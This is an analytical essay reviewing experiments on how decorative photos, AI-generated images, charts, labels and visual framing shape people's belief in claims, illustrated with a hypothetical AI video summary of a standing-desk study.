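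Fluency and pseudo-evidence are hard to separate, since a related photo usually makes a claim easier to imagine and can also be read as support for it. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz, in *When photos backfire* (2021), found a type of claim for which the two explanations predict different results. Their participants judged comparisons such as "Shrimp will have increased more in price than Roses", where shrimp is the subject and roses are the referent, the thing the subject is compared with. Earlier research suggests that people think about the subject first and then check it against the referent. A photo of shrimp should therefore make the comparison easier to process, and a photo of roses should make it harder. If people treat photos as evidence, either photo should make the claim more believable, because both are related to it.

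The table gives the share of claims that people judged true in two online experiments.

| Photo shown with the claim | Experiment 1 (603 people) | Experiment 2 (597 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | 57.7% | 55.8% |
| None | 53.1% | 51.7% |
| The referent | 47.7% | 49.5% |

Photos of the subject raised acceptance and photos of the referent lowered it, as the fluency explanation predicts. The drop in the second experiment could have been due to chance, but it was reliable when the researchers pooled both experiments. When the goods were obscure, such as betel, photos of the subject raised acceptance by 8.9 points in the first experiment and 7.0 in the second. For everyday goods such as milk, they added less than two points, presumably because people can picture milk without help. Photos of the referent lowered acceptance mainly for everyday goods, where they interrupted thinking that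 would otherwise have been easy.

A defender of pseudo-evidence could reply that a photo makes a product seem important, and that important products seem likelier to rise in price. This would also predict that a photo of the subject raises acceptance of the claim and a photo of the referent lowers it. Zhang and colleagues reasonably answer that this doesn't explain why familiarity changed the results. A more direct test would use claims that one product's price will fall more than another's. A photo of the subject should then lower acceptance if it makes a price rise seem likely, and raise acceptance if it makes the sentence easier to process. The researchers also inferred ease of processing from the order in which people are thought to make comparisons, rather than measuring it.

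If they are right, the smiling woman may do little to make the claim about standing desks feel true, because most people can easily imagine a standing desk. Pictures might have more effect in a summary of a paper on nuclear clocks, like the one Scientific American's reporter put through NotebookLM. King-Nyberg cites similar work by Abed and colleagues (2017), in which photos influenced judgments about little-known people more than judgments about close friends. This is a problem for AI summaries, since people probably want a summary most when they don't know the subject.

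### How large the effect is

Across a selection of earlier studies, King-Nyberg found that the effect was typically around d = 0.20. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. If the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, a d of 0.20 is a difference of four points. King-Nyberg found a similar difference in the standard procedure, where people judge each claim while its photo is on the screen. The model's estimated acceptance rate was 54% without a photo and 58% with one. At those rates, a participant who judged 28 claims with photos would call about one more of them true than if the photos were absent.

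Ratings on a scale are more useful than yes-or-no answers for measuring persuasive distortion. In one of the 2015 experiments, 65 British students rated 87 false claims from 1 (definitely false) to 9 (definitely true). The average rating was 5.25 with a related photo and 5.06 without, a difference of a little over two points on a scale from 0 to 100. The invented desk study video made its viewers 15 points surer than readers of the text. Decorative pictures alone would be unlikely to produce a gap that large if they worked as they do with trivia.

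The published estimates may also be too high, since journals have tended to prefer positive results. King-Nyberg's six experiments, with 1,752 participants in total, are a useful check because all were preregistered, with plans made public before the data came in, and because the thesis includes the one that found no effect. The pooled estimate for the standard procedure was d = 0.21, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.28. However, this leaves out the fifth experiment, which found no effect, even though its standard condition directly repeated an earlier one. Including it, weighted by sample size, would lower the estimate to about 0.19, which is still a small positive effect.

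King-Nyberg noted in 2025 that nobody had carried out a formal meta-analysis of the photo effect, and none seems to have appeared since. By contrast, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies, with 31,184 participants, of people's tendency to rate repeated statements as truer. Repetition also appears to have a stronger effect than photos. In King-Nyberg's fourth and sixth experiments, people who had already seen the claims once called 73% or 74% of them true, compared with 56% for people seeing them for the first time, a difference of about 17 points, or four times the effect of a photo. A video that states its main finding in the introduction, on a title card and again at the end may therefore persuade viewers more through repetition than through its pictures.

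The four-point average also hides differences between claims. In King-Nyberg's standard procedure, photos lowered acceptance of 12 of the 56 claims. With effects this small, some of these reversals must be due to chance, but a few recurred from one experiment to the next. People were much less likely to believe that a sea urchin's mouth is on its top when they saw a photo, perhaps because they looked for a mouth and didn't find one. A photo of Alberto Fujimori, who was of Japanese descent, made people less likely to believe that he had been president of Peru. In both cases viewers may have taken the picture as evidence, and in Fujimori's case it misled them. Viewers may do the same with an image that a designer or an image model added only as decoration. When King-Nyberg removed the five claims with the strongest reversals, the estimate for the standard procedure rose from 0.21 to 0.28, but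 dropping the least favourable items would raise almost any average.

The effect of photos also seems to depend on how quickly people answer. The model predicted that people who answered after two seconds would accept 73% of claims with photos and 67% of those without. For answers that took ten seconds, the figures were 56% and 54%, so the gap shrank from six points to two. This fits the idea that truthiness is a quick impression which further thought can correct. But participants chose their own pace, and many did the experiment unsupervised on their own computers. The claims they spent longer on may have differed in other ways from those they judged quickly, so the result doesn't prove that slowing people down would protect them.

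### From trivia to an AI summary

Someone who wants to use these experiments as evidence about AI summaries has to argue roughly as follows:

1. A related decorative picture makes people somewhat more likely to accept a claim.
2. It still does so when every claim has a picture.
3. It still does so when the claims form a connected argument that lasts for minutes.
4. Generated pictures work in the same way as the photographs in the experiments.
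5. So decorative pictures leave viewers of an AI summary surer of its claims than readers of the same text.

The experiments support the opening premise well, at least for unfamiliar claims. The assumption about a picture for every claim is the weakest, because Newman and colleagues found no effect when they tested it in 2015. In all their earlier experiments, each person saw some claims with photos and some without. This time they ran two experiments with 301 people each and divided the participants into three groups, which saw a related photo with every claim, an unrelated photo with every claim, or no photos. The groups were about equally willing to say "true".

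In the research group's experiments where the same people saw claims with and without photos, related photos shifted the response criterion towards "true" by 0.16 in one set and 0.17 in another. When each participant saw claims only with photos or only without them, the shift was −0.02 (95% interval −0.11 to 0.07). For people who would otherwise accept half of the claims, a shift of 0.16 means accepting about 56%, while −0.02 means accepting about 49%.

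Newman and colleagues suggest that people judge ease against a standard. A claim with a photo feels easy next to one without, but when every claim has a photo, none feels easier than expected. Alternatively, photos may stand out as clues only when some claims lack them. The researchers doubt that people simply learned to ignore the pictures, because in a similar experiment that recorded response times, people took slightly longer over claims with photos throughout. Either of the first two explanations would weaken the inference from these experiments to Video Overviews, which always have something on the screen and so give viewers no unillustrated sentences for comparison.

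King-Nyberg replies that the test may have been too weak. When separate groups see the different versions, ordinary differences between people add noise that a comparison within each person largely removes. With about 100 people in each group, either experiment alone had about a three-in-ten chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.20. Pooling the two gives a more precise estimate, and the upper end of its interval, 0.07, corresponds to an increase of about three percentage points. The data therefore fit poorly with the six-point effect that the research group found in its other experiments, but they are compatible with an effect of two or three points. Contrast clearly matters, but these experiments can't show that the effect disappears without it.

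Even when every claim in a summary has a picture, the claims may still contrast, because some pictures relate to their claims and others don't. In three of the 2015 experiments, with 628 participants, each person saw a mixture of related photos, unrelated photos and no photos. Participants answered "true" more often for claims with related photos than for claims with unrelated ones, which they judged about the same as claims with no photo. The desk study video also mixes related and unrelated pictures. It shows a woman at a standing desk with "Office workers used standing desks", but a garden with the sentence about the missing control group. Image models will often face this problem, because a desk is easy to draw and the absence of a control group is hard to draw. If the laboratory result carries over, viewers would be slightly more likely to believe a video's findings than its caveats,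 even though both have pictures. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the participants in those three experiments also saw claims with no picture, which may have been the baseline for their judgments. Slide decks and infographics that illustrate only some of their points are closer to the original experiments.

Trivia also differs from a summary in how much evidence it gives people. Someone who doesn't know whether cactuses can reproduce by parthenogenesis has little but a feeling to go on. A good summary of the desk study tells a listener the size of the change, the interval and that there was no control group. If she understands these details, she has better grounds than a feeling, so decorative pictures should have a weaker effect. But a listener who doesn't know why a control group matters may be no better off than the person guessing about cactuses. The participants also judged whether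 a claim was true, not whether a source supported it.

Viewers also start with more trust in a summary, since most probably assume that the narrator is reporting the study correctly. This might leave little room for a picture to increase belief. But in King-Nyberg's delayed judgments, people already accepted 75% of the claims without photos, and photos still added five percentage points, which suggests that pictures can increase belief even when it is already high.

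The difference between quick and slow answers suggests that an effect on a three-second judgment could fade over several minutes. But a long video doesn't necessarily give viewers long to think about each claim. The desk study video has four sentences in half a minute, or seven and a half seconds each, and the next sentence starts whether or not the viewer has finished thinking about the last. A viewer can pause at "no control group" and go back to the result, but may be less likely to do so than a reader. The experiments with delayed judgments also suggest that the effect can occur even when people don't answer immediately.

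### Photographs and generated pictures

The written descriptions from 2012 are the best reason to expect generated pictures to raise belief. If a list of words such as "political leader; podium" can do so, a watercolour of a politician at a podium probably can too. The fluency explanation requires only that the picture bring the subject to mind. A generated image could do this better than a photograph, because the system makes it to fit the sentence, while an editor has to choose from existing photographs.

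Experiments with news, however, suggest that AI-generated images can make claims less believable. Duestad, Foss and colleagues (2025), in *Pictures or It didn't Happen!*, reported early results in which such images reduced belief in headlines, especially those from news institutions. Labeling the images as AI-generated didn't seem to reduce this effect. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a study with 11,044 participants, such labels on images made people less likely to believe political news posts, including true ones. A loss of trust in both true and false claims is again a shift in the response criterion, this time towards "false".

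Other evidence suggests that many people don't pay much attention to where a picture came from. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter was about the same with either image, and participants were poor at recalling the picture's origin afterwards. The experiment compared only two kinds of image, so it can't show whether either made the article more convincing than no image. In *The influence of incorrectly labelled AI-generated images on subjective feelings of truth*, Grubbs (2025) used the truthiness method in three experiments, but with images labelled "AI-generated", so the experiments tested the effect of the label as well as the picture.

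The distrust found with news may not extend to AI summaries. Readers have reason to feel deceived when they discover that a newspaper illustrated a real event with an invented picture. But someone who asks Gemini Notebook for a watercolour video about a paper already knows the pictures are generated, and has no reason to hold that against the paper. If she sees the pictures as harmless, they could still make the claims easier to take in. The missing experiment is fairly simple and would give people the same narrated summary with either generated decorative pictures or a blank screen, then ask how sure they were of supported and unsupported claims.

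Style matters less when a picture only brings an object to mind, such as a desk, than when it seems to show what happened. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025), realistic images that appeared to give strong evidence for false headlines predicted greater belief in them.

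## Generated images that look like evidence

A chart or a photograph of a patient seems to record something that happened, while a picture of a desk only reminds viewers what a desk looks like. A viewer who trusts such a chart or photograph is drawing a sensible conclusion from what looks like a record, rather than relying on a feeling of ease, as in the truthiness effect. But no such record exists if software generated the image without a real source.

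### When a picture counts as evidence

A picture has probative value for a claim if it should change how confident a reasonable person is that the claim is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the size of that change. It works with odds, so 30% confidence becomes 30 to 70, or about 0.43.

odds after = odds before × P(picture | claim true) / P(picture | claim false)

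The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, compares how likely this picture is to appear if the claim is true with how likely it is to appear if the claim is false. An X-ray of a broken arm has a very high ratio for the claim that the arm is broken, because healthy arms hardly ever produce such X-rays. A picture that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and no probative value.

Suppose the desk study video shows a realistic picture of a smiling woman with the caption "Participant, week 12". A viewer who is 30% confident that standing desks relieve back pain assumes the researchers took the picture, and thinks they would be three times as likely to have one like it if the desks work than if they don't. Her odds rise from 0.43 to 1.29, which is a confidence of 56%. But the image model drew a smiling woman because the script mentioned falling pain, and it would have done so whether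 or not the desks had caused the fall. The correct ratio is therefore 1, and the viewer should have stayed at 30%. Even a real photograph would justify a ratio only slightly above 1, because the researchers could choose whom to photograph and back pain often improves on its own.

Charts are different because they can present the source's own evidence. An accurate chart of the desk study is as strong as evidence as the numbers it plots, and may make them easier to understand. Someone who hasn't read the study can't tell an invented chart from an accurate one by looking. The table lists what a viewer could reasonably conclude from each of three pictures.

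| Picture | What it conveys | What the desk study supports |
|---|---|---|
| A generic photo of a standing desk | Standing desks look like this. | This is common knowledge and says nothing about the result. |
| A realistic woman, captioned "Participant, week 12" | This woman took part. She felt better by week 12. Her improvement was typical. | The study describes no individual participant. |
| A steep falling line with no numbers | The researchers measured pain repeatedly. It fell steadily. The fall was large and certain. | The study gives one average change of 0.6 points and an interval that includes no change. |

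The study also doesn't give the workers' average pain at the start, so anyone who draws a line showing pain falling over time has to invent a starting point. If it were 5.0, the line would end at 4.4. That drop takes up 6% of the chart's height on an axis from 0 to 10 and 75% on an axis from 4.3 to 5.1, though both charts plot the numbers correctly. If the chart shows no numbers, viewers can judge the drop only by the slope.

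### Realistic pictures and false headlines

*People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, by Guo, Zhong and Hu, examines how such pictures relate to belief. In the study, 212 American participants each saw 40 headlines with images. The 20 true headlines came with real photographs. For the 20 false ones, the researchers collected photograph-like images that people had made with the generator Midjourney, and wrote headlines to match. The topics were animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena.

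Participants rated each image from 0 to 10 for realism and surprise, then saw its headline and rated how much evidence the image gave for it on the same scale. In a second round, they rated their belief in each headline, also from 0 to 10. For false headlines, each extra point of realism was associated with 0.36 more points of belief, and each extra point of evidence strength with 0.29 more, holding the other ratings constant. Surprise had no detectable association with belief. An image rated five points higher on both realism and evidence strength would be associated with about 3.25 more points of belief.

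These are associations between ratings, because the researchers didn't randomly assign realistic and unrealistic versions of the same image. Someone who already finds a headline plausible may see its picture as stronger evidence. This is less of a problem for the realism ratings, which participants gave before they saw the headline. But the headlines described the images, so a bizarre scene would probably get both a low realism rating and an unbelievable headline. A better test would show one group a headline with a realistic picture, a second group the same headline with a less realistic picture of the same scene, and a third group the headline alone. This experiment had no headline-only group, so it can't show that any of the images made a headline more believable than text alone.

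Corrections reduced participants' average belief in the false headlines from 4.14 to 2.13. Neither realism nor evidence strength predicted how much belief remained, or how well people remembered the corrections a week later. But this was an easy test for corrections, because the researchers left the images out of this part of the experiment and told participants to base their new ratings on the corrections. A label that says "this headline is FALSE" also can't be applied to the steep line in the desk study video, because the line has no headline.

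A warning about the evidence itself may be less effective. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people, in which participants watched a deepfake of a person who appeared to confess to a crime or a moral transgression. A deepfake is an AI-made video of someone doing or saying something they never did or said. The video continued to influence participants even when they had been warned beforehand that it was fake.

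Looking carefully at images may slightly reduce belief in false headlines. Guo and colleagues recruited another 150 people, who rated their belief in the headlines without rating the images first. They believed the false headlines more than the original group did (4.41 compared with 4.14) and the true ones about equally. The difference is small, though, and the two groups signed up separately.

Repetition can make a picture seem more genuine. In *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026) showed people real and AI-generated images, and later asked them to judge some of these again along with new ones. Participants found the repeated images more credible, whether they were genuine or not. According to Tel Aviv University's *Seeing Is Believing?*, participants judged whether an image showed a real object or event, and the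 effect was stronger among people who were generally more sceptical of the images. If a video shows the same "participant" at the start and the end, viewers may become surer that she exists. The experiment didn't test whether they would also become surer that standing desks work.

### Brain scans as a test case

A scientific-looking picture may persuade people even when it adds nothing to the text. Psychologists have tested this most thoroughly with brain scans, in which coloured patches mark active areas. McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, gave 156 students three short articles about invented studies with faulty reasoning. One argued that watching television improves mathematical skill because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Each student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture. Students were more inclined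 to agree that the scientific reasoning made sense when the article had a brain image. The bar graph made the article seem better written but no better reasoned.

Their second experiment, with 128 students, compared the brain image with an equally colourful map of brain activity that looked less like a brain. The brain image did better, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance on the usual two-sided test. In the third, 108 students read a real BBC article about using brain scans to detect lies, and those who saw a brain image agreed more with the article's conclusion. This was the largest of the three effects, at d = 0.40, or 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

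Other researchers cited the finding widely, often in stronger terms than the original paper used. Michael, Newman and colleagues wanted to build on it but had trouble reproducing it. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013), they ran versions of the third experiment ten times, with 1,971 people in total. When they combined their results with the original data, the brain image raised agreement by only 0.07 points (95% interval 0.00 to 0.14). That is a little over 2% of the scale's length, about as much as decorative photographs added to ratings of trivia claims.

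Words about the brain had a clearer effect. Michael and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which people read bad explanations with or without neuroscience language. People rated the explanations with that language 0.40 points more satisfying on a seven-point scale. The lie-detection article was already full of such language, which may have left little for the picture to add. This suggests that technical terms in an AI summary's script deserve at least as much suspicion as a brain scan on the screen.

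These results are reassuring about pictures that merely look scientific, but less so about invented charts. The brain images in McCabe and Castel's experiments showed only what the text had already stated, while the steep line adds a finding that the desk study doesn't contain. Almost anyone can also see that a line goes down, whereas people need some training to read a brain scan. Michael and colleagues suggest that to many readers a scan may be no more helpful than an ink blot.

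### Charts drawn by an image model

Spreadsheet software calculates the height of each bar from the data, but an image model generates a picture from a description, so it can print the right number above a bar of the wrong height. *IGenBench* (2026) tested ten image models on 600 infographics and checked each result with a list of yes-or-no questions. The best model passed 90% of the checks, but only 49% of its infographics passed all of them. The two figures are compatible because an infographic with seven independent checks, each with a 90% chance of success, would pass all seven about 48% of the time. Every model had trouble with data, and accuracy was just 21% on the questions about whether an infographic included all of its data. The test dates from January 2026, and newer models probably do better, but even a rare mistake matters if it is in the bar that shows the main result.

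Viewers can't count on noticing that a chart was AI-generated. *SYNCRED-BENCH* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 images with false content, made with OpenAI's GPT Image 2 in formats that people tend to trust, such as official notices, receipts, exam papers, charts and dashboards. A majority vote of human annotators identified 63% of them as AI-generated, but also wrongly flagged 27% of a set of real images. Fifteen AI models did worse on average, catching 31% of the generated images overall and 25% of the charts and similar displays. Among the models with few false alarms, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, catching about 70%. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested. Yang and colleagues treated every generated image as untrustworthy, which makes sense for a forged receipt. But a generated chart in a summary may have all the right numbers, so knowing that it was generated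 wouldn't tell a viewer whether to believe it.

Not every change to a scientific picture misleads. In *May (A)I Beautify Your Visualization?*, Borkiewicz, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 95 visualization researchers, practitioners and scientists to rate how acceptable fifteen changes to a three-dimensional scene were, from 0 to 5. The examples below had the highest and lowest average ratings when the experts imagined a human designer making the change.

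| Change | Average acceptability |
|---|---|
| Moving the camera | 3.38 |
| Smoothing | 3.27 |
| Changing the lighting | 3.19 |
| Leaving out a feature | 1.62 |
| Adding a feature | 1.61 |
| Changing the shape | 1.40 |

The experts judged changes by whether they affected how people would interpret the data. They rated smoothing among the most acceptable changes even though it alters the data, and rated camera blur, which alters only the presentation, much lower. By that standard, a new colour scheme for a chart of the desk study is usually fine, but drawing a line through twelve weeks of measurements that the study doesn't report adds a feature, and leaving out the interval removes one. One expert objected to natural-looking depictions of extreme events because they imply "details that are not known". The same objection applies to the smiling participant.

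The experts gave every change a lower rating when they imagined an AI system making it, even though the pictures were identical. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated AI-enhanced pictures 2.21 for social media posts and 0.96 for research papers. A shared video summary is a social media post meant to represent a research paper, so it isn't obvious which standard applies. The survey used one example of each change, and none was an ordinary bar or line chart. It measured which changes professionals consider acceptable but didn't test whether those changes leave an audience's beliefs intact.

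### Would labels solve the problem?

Labelling generated pictures is an obvious way to keep viewers from mistaking them for records. China has required labels on all AI-generated content since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act also includes labelling requirements. The case for labels is stronger for pictures than for arguments. A photograph is evidence only because of how it was made, whereas readers can judge an argument on its merits whoever wrote it.

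Labels reduce belief in misleading images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans a social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Across two experiments, labels lowered belief in the posts' claims by an average of 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. In the first, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 and "manipulated" by 0.27. Because every post was misleading, the experiments couldn't show whether labels help people tell accurate claims from misleading ones.

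Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) also included accurate claims in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*. They surveyed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU, who judged 24 posts. Half of the claims were true, and half of each kind came with an AI-generated image. Only some participants saw AI labels. With labels, people rejected 84.9% of the false claims that had AI images, up from 82.1% without them. But they also became less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. Overall, people accepted 41% of true claims with labels and 43% without, and 28% of false claims in both cases. Their ability to tell true claims from false ones, measured by d′, fell from 0.47 to 0.41, a small difference that only just reached statistical significance.

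People seem to have read the label as a warning about the claim, and the lack of one as a sign that the claim was true, so labelling mistakes can mislead them. In one group, a third of the posts had the wrong label or wrongly lacked one, and participants were more likely to believe false claims with AI images than participants who saw correct labels. Grubbs also used incorrect labels, and tested people's memory for the claims as well as how true the claims felt. Incorrect labels let researchers change what people think about a picture's origin without changing the picture.

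Labelling some images can also make unlabelled ones more credible. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), asked 877 Germans whether the events in twelve posts had really happened. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by about a fifth as much. A video that labels the smiling woman might therefore make an unlabelled chart slightly more convincing. That would be welcome if the chart came from the study, but not if the software drew it. Some viewers will distrust a genuine figure anyway. In the newspaper experiment by Adena and colleagues, many participants thought even the news agency's real photograph was synthetic, and labels did little to correct such mistakes.

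Studies of AI labels on text have had mixed results. The Debrief reported on an experiment in the *Journal of Science Communication* in which more than 400 people judged social media posts about science. Disclosing that AI had produced a post made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible, the reverse of what a label should do. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found that labels hardly changed how persuasive a message was. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some nothing about the author. The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no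 label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96).

The AI label didn't make the argument less convincing, even though about nine in ten people who saw a label believed it. The word "expert" in the label may have made the argument more persuasive, and Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in mid-2024, when people had less experience with AI. But if the result carries over to narration, a label on a whole video might make viewers doubt its pictures while having little effect on how convincing they find its script.

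People who generated a summary themselves learn almost nothing from the label "AI-generated". They would learn more from a label that explains how a picture relates to the source, such as "illustration, not a participant" or "redrawn from the study's results". If the picture of the smiling woman had the first of these labels, viewers would know to give it a likelihood ratio of 1. A label would not be enough for the steep line, which would have to be replaced with a chart showing the desk study's 0.6-point change, its interval and a numbered axis.

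## How the choice of images frames a subject

The steep line and the captioned participant could mislead viewers because they added something to the desk study, but pictures can also mislead when every one of them matches the source. A half-minute video has room for only a few pictures, so the choice of pictures determines which part of the study viewers see. Communication researchers treat this choice as a kind of framing.

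In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame a subject is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Frames typically define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement or suggest a remedy, and some do all four. Entman's example is American news during the Cold War, which often treated a foreign civil war as the problem, communist rebels as its cause, their aggression as the wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy. Omissions matter as much as inclusions. Before the 1991 Gulf War, he writes, American news discussed going to war soon or trying sanctions first, but hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so the public would have missed that option even if every report had been accurate.

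Hjarvard's *Framing* (2015) reports that Scheufele and Iyengar would reserve the term "framing" for cases where the information stays the same and only its presentation changes. In the classic example, 72% of people chose a programme described as saving 200 of 600 lives, but only 22% chose the same programme when the description said that 400 people would die. Scheufele and Iyengar complain that most framing research changes the information too, which they liken to comparing reactions to a Gauguin and a Matisse instead of to one painting in different frames. Hjarvard replies that outside the laboratory, two accounts almost never contain exactly the same information. The objection is fair for pictures, since two photographs of different people always differ in content. Visual framing is therefore more like omission than a change of wording.

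Images frame a subject by what they show and how they show it. Lee, Han and Park (2026), in *Visual Framing for News Stance Detection via Image Generation*, used a language model to plan pictures for news articles at four levels: the people and objects in the picture, its style (such as camera angle and brightness), the associations it should evoke, and whose interests it serves. For an article sympathetic to a South Korean labour bill, the plan included a subcontracted worker with rusty chains breaking off his wrists. It also listed things to leave out, such as flames and damaged factories. A plan for an article on the employers' side might well have included the flames and damaged factories and left out the worker and his breaking chains.

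An image frames a subject when it favours one conclusion over another, even if it contains no false claim. A decorative photo, by contrast, can make either of two opposite claims seem truer. The same image can have both effects. One way to tell them apart is to replace the image with another that fits the source equally well. If viewers' conclusions change, the original was more than decoration.

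### Why pictures frame differently from sentences

Pictures cannot easily express an argument such as "Pain fell, but there was no control group, so the desks may not be the reason", because "but", "no", "so" and "may" are hard to draw. *Analog, Not Digital* (Messaris, 1993) explains that words are mostly arbitrary symbols, while pictures work by resembling what they depict. Nothing in an office looks like "not" or "may". An illustrator can put a red cross over a standing desk, but the cross is itself an arbitrary symbol, and viewers still see a desk. Charts can show uncertainty only because readers have learned what the axes and bars mean.

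A picture has to show particular people, so it also represents averages poorly. An average fall of 0.6 points could mean that nearly every worker improved a little, or that a few improved a lot and the rest didn't improve at all. A drawing of one relieved woman fits either case but suggests that she is typical. Drawing ten workers with different expressions wouldn't help much, because the desk study doesn't report how many improved, so the illustrator would have to invent the proportion.

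*Putting the image back into the frame* (Geise and Baden, 2015) argues that people process pictures and text in the same steps: they notice some parts, decode them, relate them to each other and integrate the result. But grammar shows a reader how the parts of a sentence relate, while someone looking at a picture has to work out more of this herself. Two viewers can therefore draw different conclusions from the same image, which makes a visual frame hard to check.

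### Two accurate sets of pictures

Suppose two videos use the same four sentences about the desk study. In one, a man presses a hand to his lower back, a woman shifts her weight at a standing desk, and a third worker rubs his neck under a strip light. In the other, a woman types at a standing desk with her shoulders loose, two colleagues chat across raised desks, and an unused chair stands against the wall.

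Both sets are compatible with the study. Some workers must have had pain at the start, because the average pain score fell, and some of the 120 probably looked comfortable at times. The table uses Entman's four functions to compare what viewers might conclude from each set.

| | Workers in pain | Relaxed workers at new desks |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Office work is hurting people. | The old desks were bad, but that is over. |
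| Cause | The job, or an employer who ignores the pain | The new desks brought relief. |
| Moral judgement | Someone should have acted sooner. | This employer looks after its staff. |
| Remedy | Something has to change, though maybe not the desks. | Buy standing desks. |

The study doesn't establish any of these conclusions. It measured pain but not what caused it, and it doesn't mention the employer's conduct. The images of relaxed workers would probably make viewers more confident that the desks work. The effect of the images of workers in pain is harder to predict, since a viewer might decide that the desks had failed or that the problem was urgent enough to try anything. Neither set of images shows that the study had no control group.

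Persuasive distortion, as defined earlier, concerns belief in a claim, but a frame can influence people without changing that belief. It can change other beliefs. If viewers of the first video are more likely than text readers to blame employers for back pain, the pictures have persuaded them of something on which the study has no evidence. How worried a viewer should be about back pain is harder to decide. There is no warranted level of worry to subtract from the viewer's, so the best comparison may be with how people feel after reading the full study.

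### Experiments with the same words and different pictures

*A Clearer Picture* (Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2015), the most informative experiment for this purpose, varied the pictures and the text separately. It showed 1,082 American adults news about the conflict in the Central African Republic, which most knew little about. One photo showed victims, to suggest an obligation to help, and another showed armed militants, to suggest that intervention was risky. The articles stressed the obligation, the risk or neither. Some participants saw only a photo or only an article, and the rest saw one of the six combinations. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for military intervention and how likely they were to discuss the conflict, donate, sign a petition or protest.

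When participants saw only a photo, the one of victims led to more support for intervention than the one of militants (4.43 compared with 4.09). When they also had an article, the photo made no detectable difference to their support, but the version of the article did. Support averaged 4.66 after the obligation version and 4.43 after the risk version. The photo still affected how likely people said they were to donate, which averaged 2.92 with the victims and 2.60 with the militants.

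Powell and colleagues concluded that text guides opinions while images guide intentions to act. The conclusion about opinions has better support. The photo clearly changed only one of the four intentions, donating, and its effect on all four combined could have been due to chance (p = 0.14). The researchers called the effects small and in need of replication. In a related 2015 paper, *Unpacking visuals*, Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues described images as enhancing framing effects without directing them. Video doesn't seem to be automatically more powerful than text. In a 2018 experiment by members of the team, summarized by NewsLab, 923 Dutch adults read an article about refugees or watched a video. The article produced stronger intentions to help, whichever frame it used.

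These results are fairly reassuring about the desk study videos, because both videos include a narrator who mentions the missing control group. But a larger experiment found that photos changed opinions when the text stayed the same. Caprini (2023), in *Visual Bias*, showed about 2,000 Americans short, social media-style news previews on five issues. The text was politically neutral, and the photo was either neutral or typical of Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning outlets. The table gives the gap between the answers of people who saw the two partisan photos. Positive numbers mean a shift towards the Democratic position.

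| Issue | What people were asked | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Police funding | How much to cut the budget, in per cent | 3.8 |
| Iran nuclear deal | The chance that President Biden would revive it | 2.0 |
| Inflation | The chance of a return to pre-pandemic levels within a year | 2.4 |
| Covid measures | Approval of how health experts handled March 2020 | 2.3 (could be chance) |
| Juneteenth | Support for the new federal holiday | −0.3 (could be chance) |

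The questions about Iran and inflation are especially useful here because they required estimates of likelihood, as a test of the desk study's viewers would. A photo contains no information about where inflation will be in a year, yet it moved the average estimate by 2.4 points out of 100 (95% interval roughly 0.1 to 4.7). Caprini chose photos with strongly partisan features, so ordinary ones would probably have had less influence. But each person saw only one photo per issue, while a video can repeat the same framing in every scene.

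Caprini's experiment and Powell's don't necessarily conflict. Caprini's previews were only a few lines long, and people could scroll past them, whereas Powell's participants had to keep an article of 200 to 300 words on the screen for at least 30 seconds. Pictures may have more influence when there is less text to guide people, though neither experiment tested this directly. If so, a 60-second clip would be riskier than a ten-minute video.

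A change of emphasis can also affect readers while leaving their opinions largely unchanged, so a study that measures only opinions can miss most of the effect. In a text-only experiment, *Lost Before Translation* (2026) compared an article about a controversial campus speaker with a version that had passed through a long chain of AI retellings. Readers rated the balance of the original at 6.46 out of 7 and that of the retold version at 4.46. The retelling also changed which considerations seemed important to them and made them less confident in their position, but their support for hosting the speaker hardly changed.

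### Generated images as frames

Lee and colleagues tested whether readers can recognize a frame in an AI-generated image. They gave 200 Korean adults the headlines and opening sentences of nine news articles. Each article came with no image, the publisher's photo, an image from a simple prompt, or an image from the four-level plan. Participants judged whether each article supported, opposed or was neutral on its issue. They were right 37.8% of the time with images from the four-level plan, 30.7% with text alone, 30.2% with images from the simple prompt and 28.0% with the publisher's photos.

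Guessing among the three possible answers would be right 33.3% of the time, so even the planned images helped only a little. The experiment also measured whether people could identify an article's position, not whether they adopted it. Still, it shows that a visual frame can make a summary more faithful, because when an article takes a side, a picture that makes this clear tells readers something true about it.

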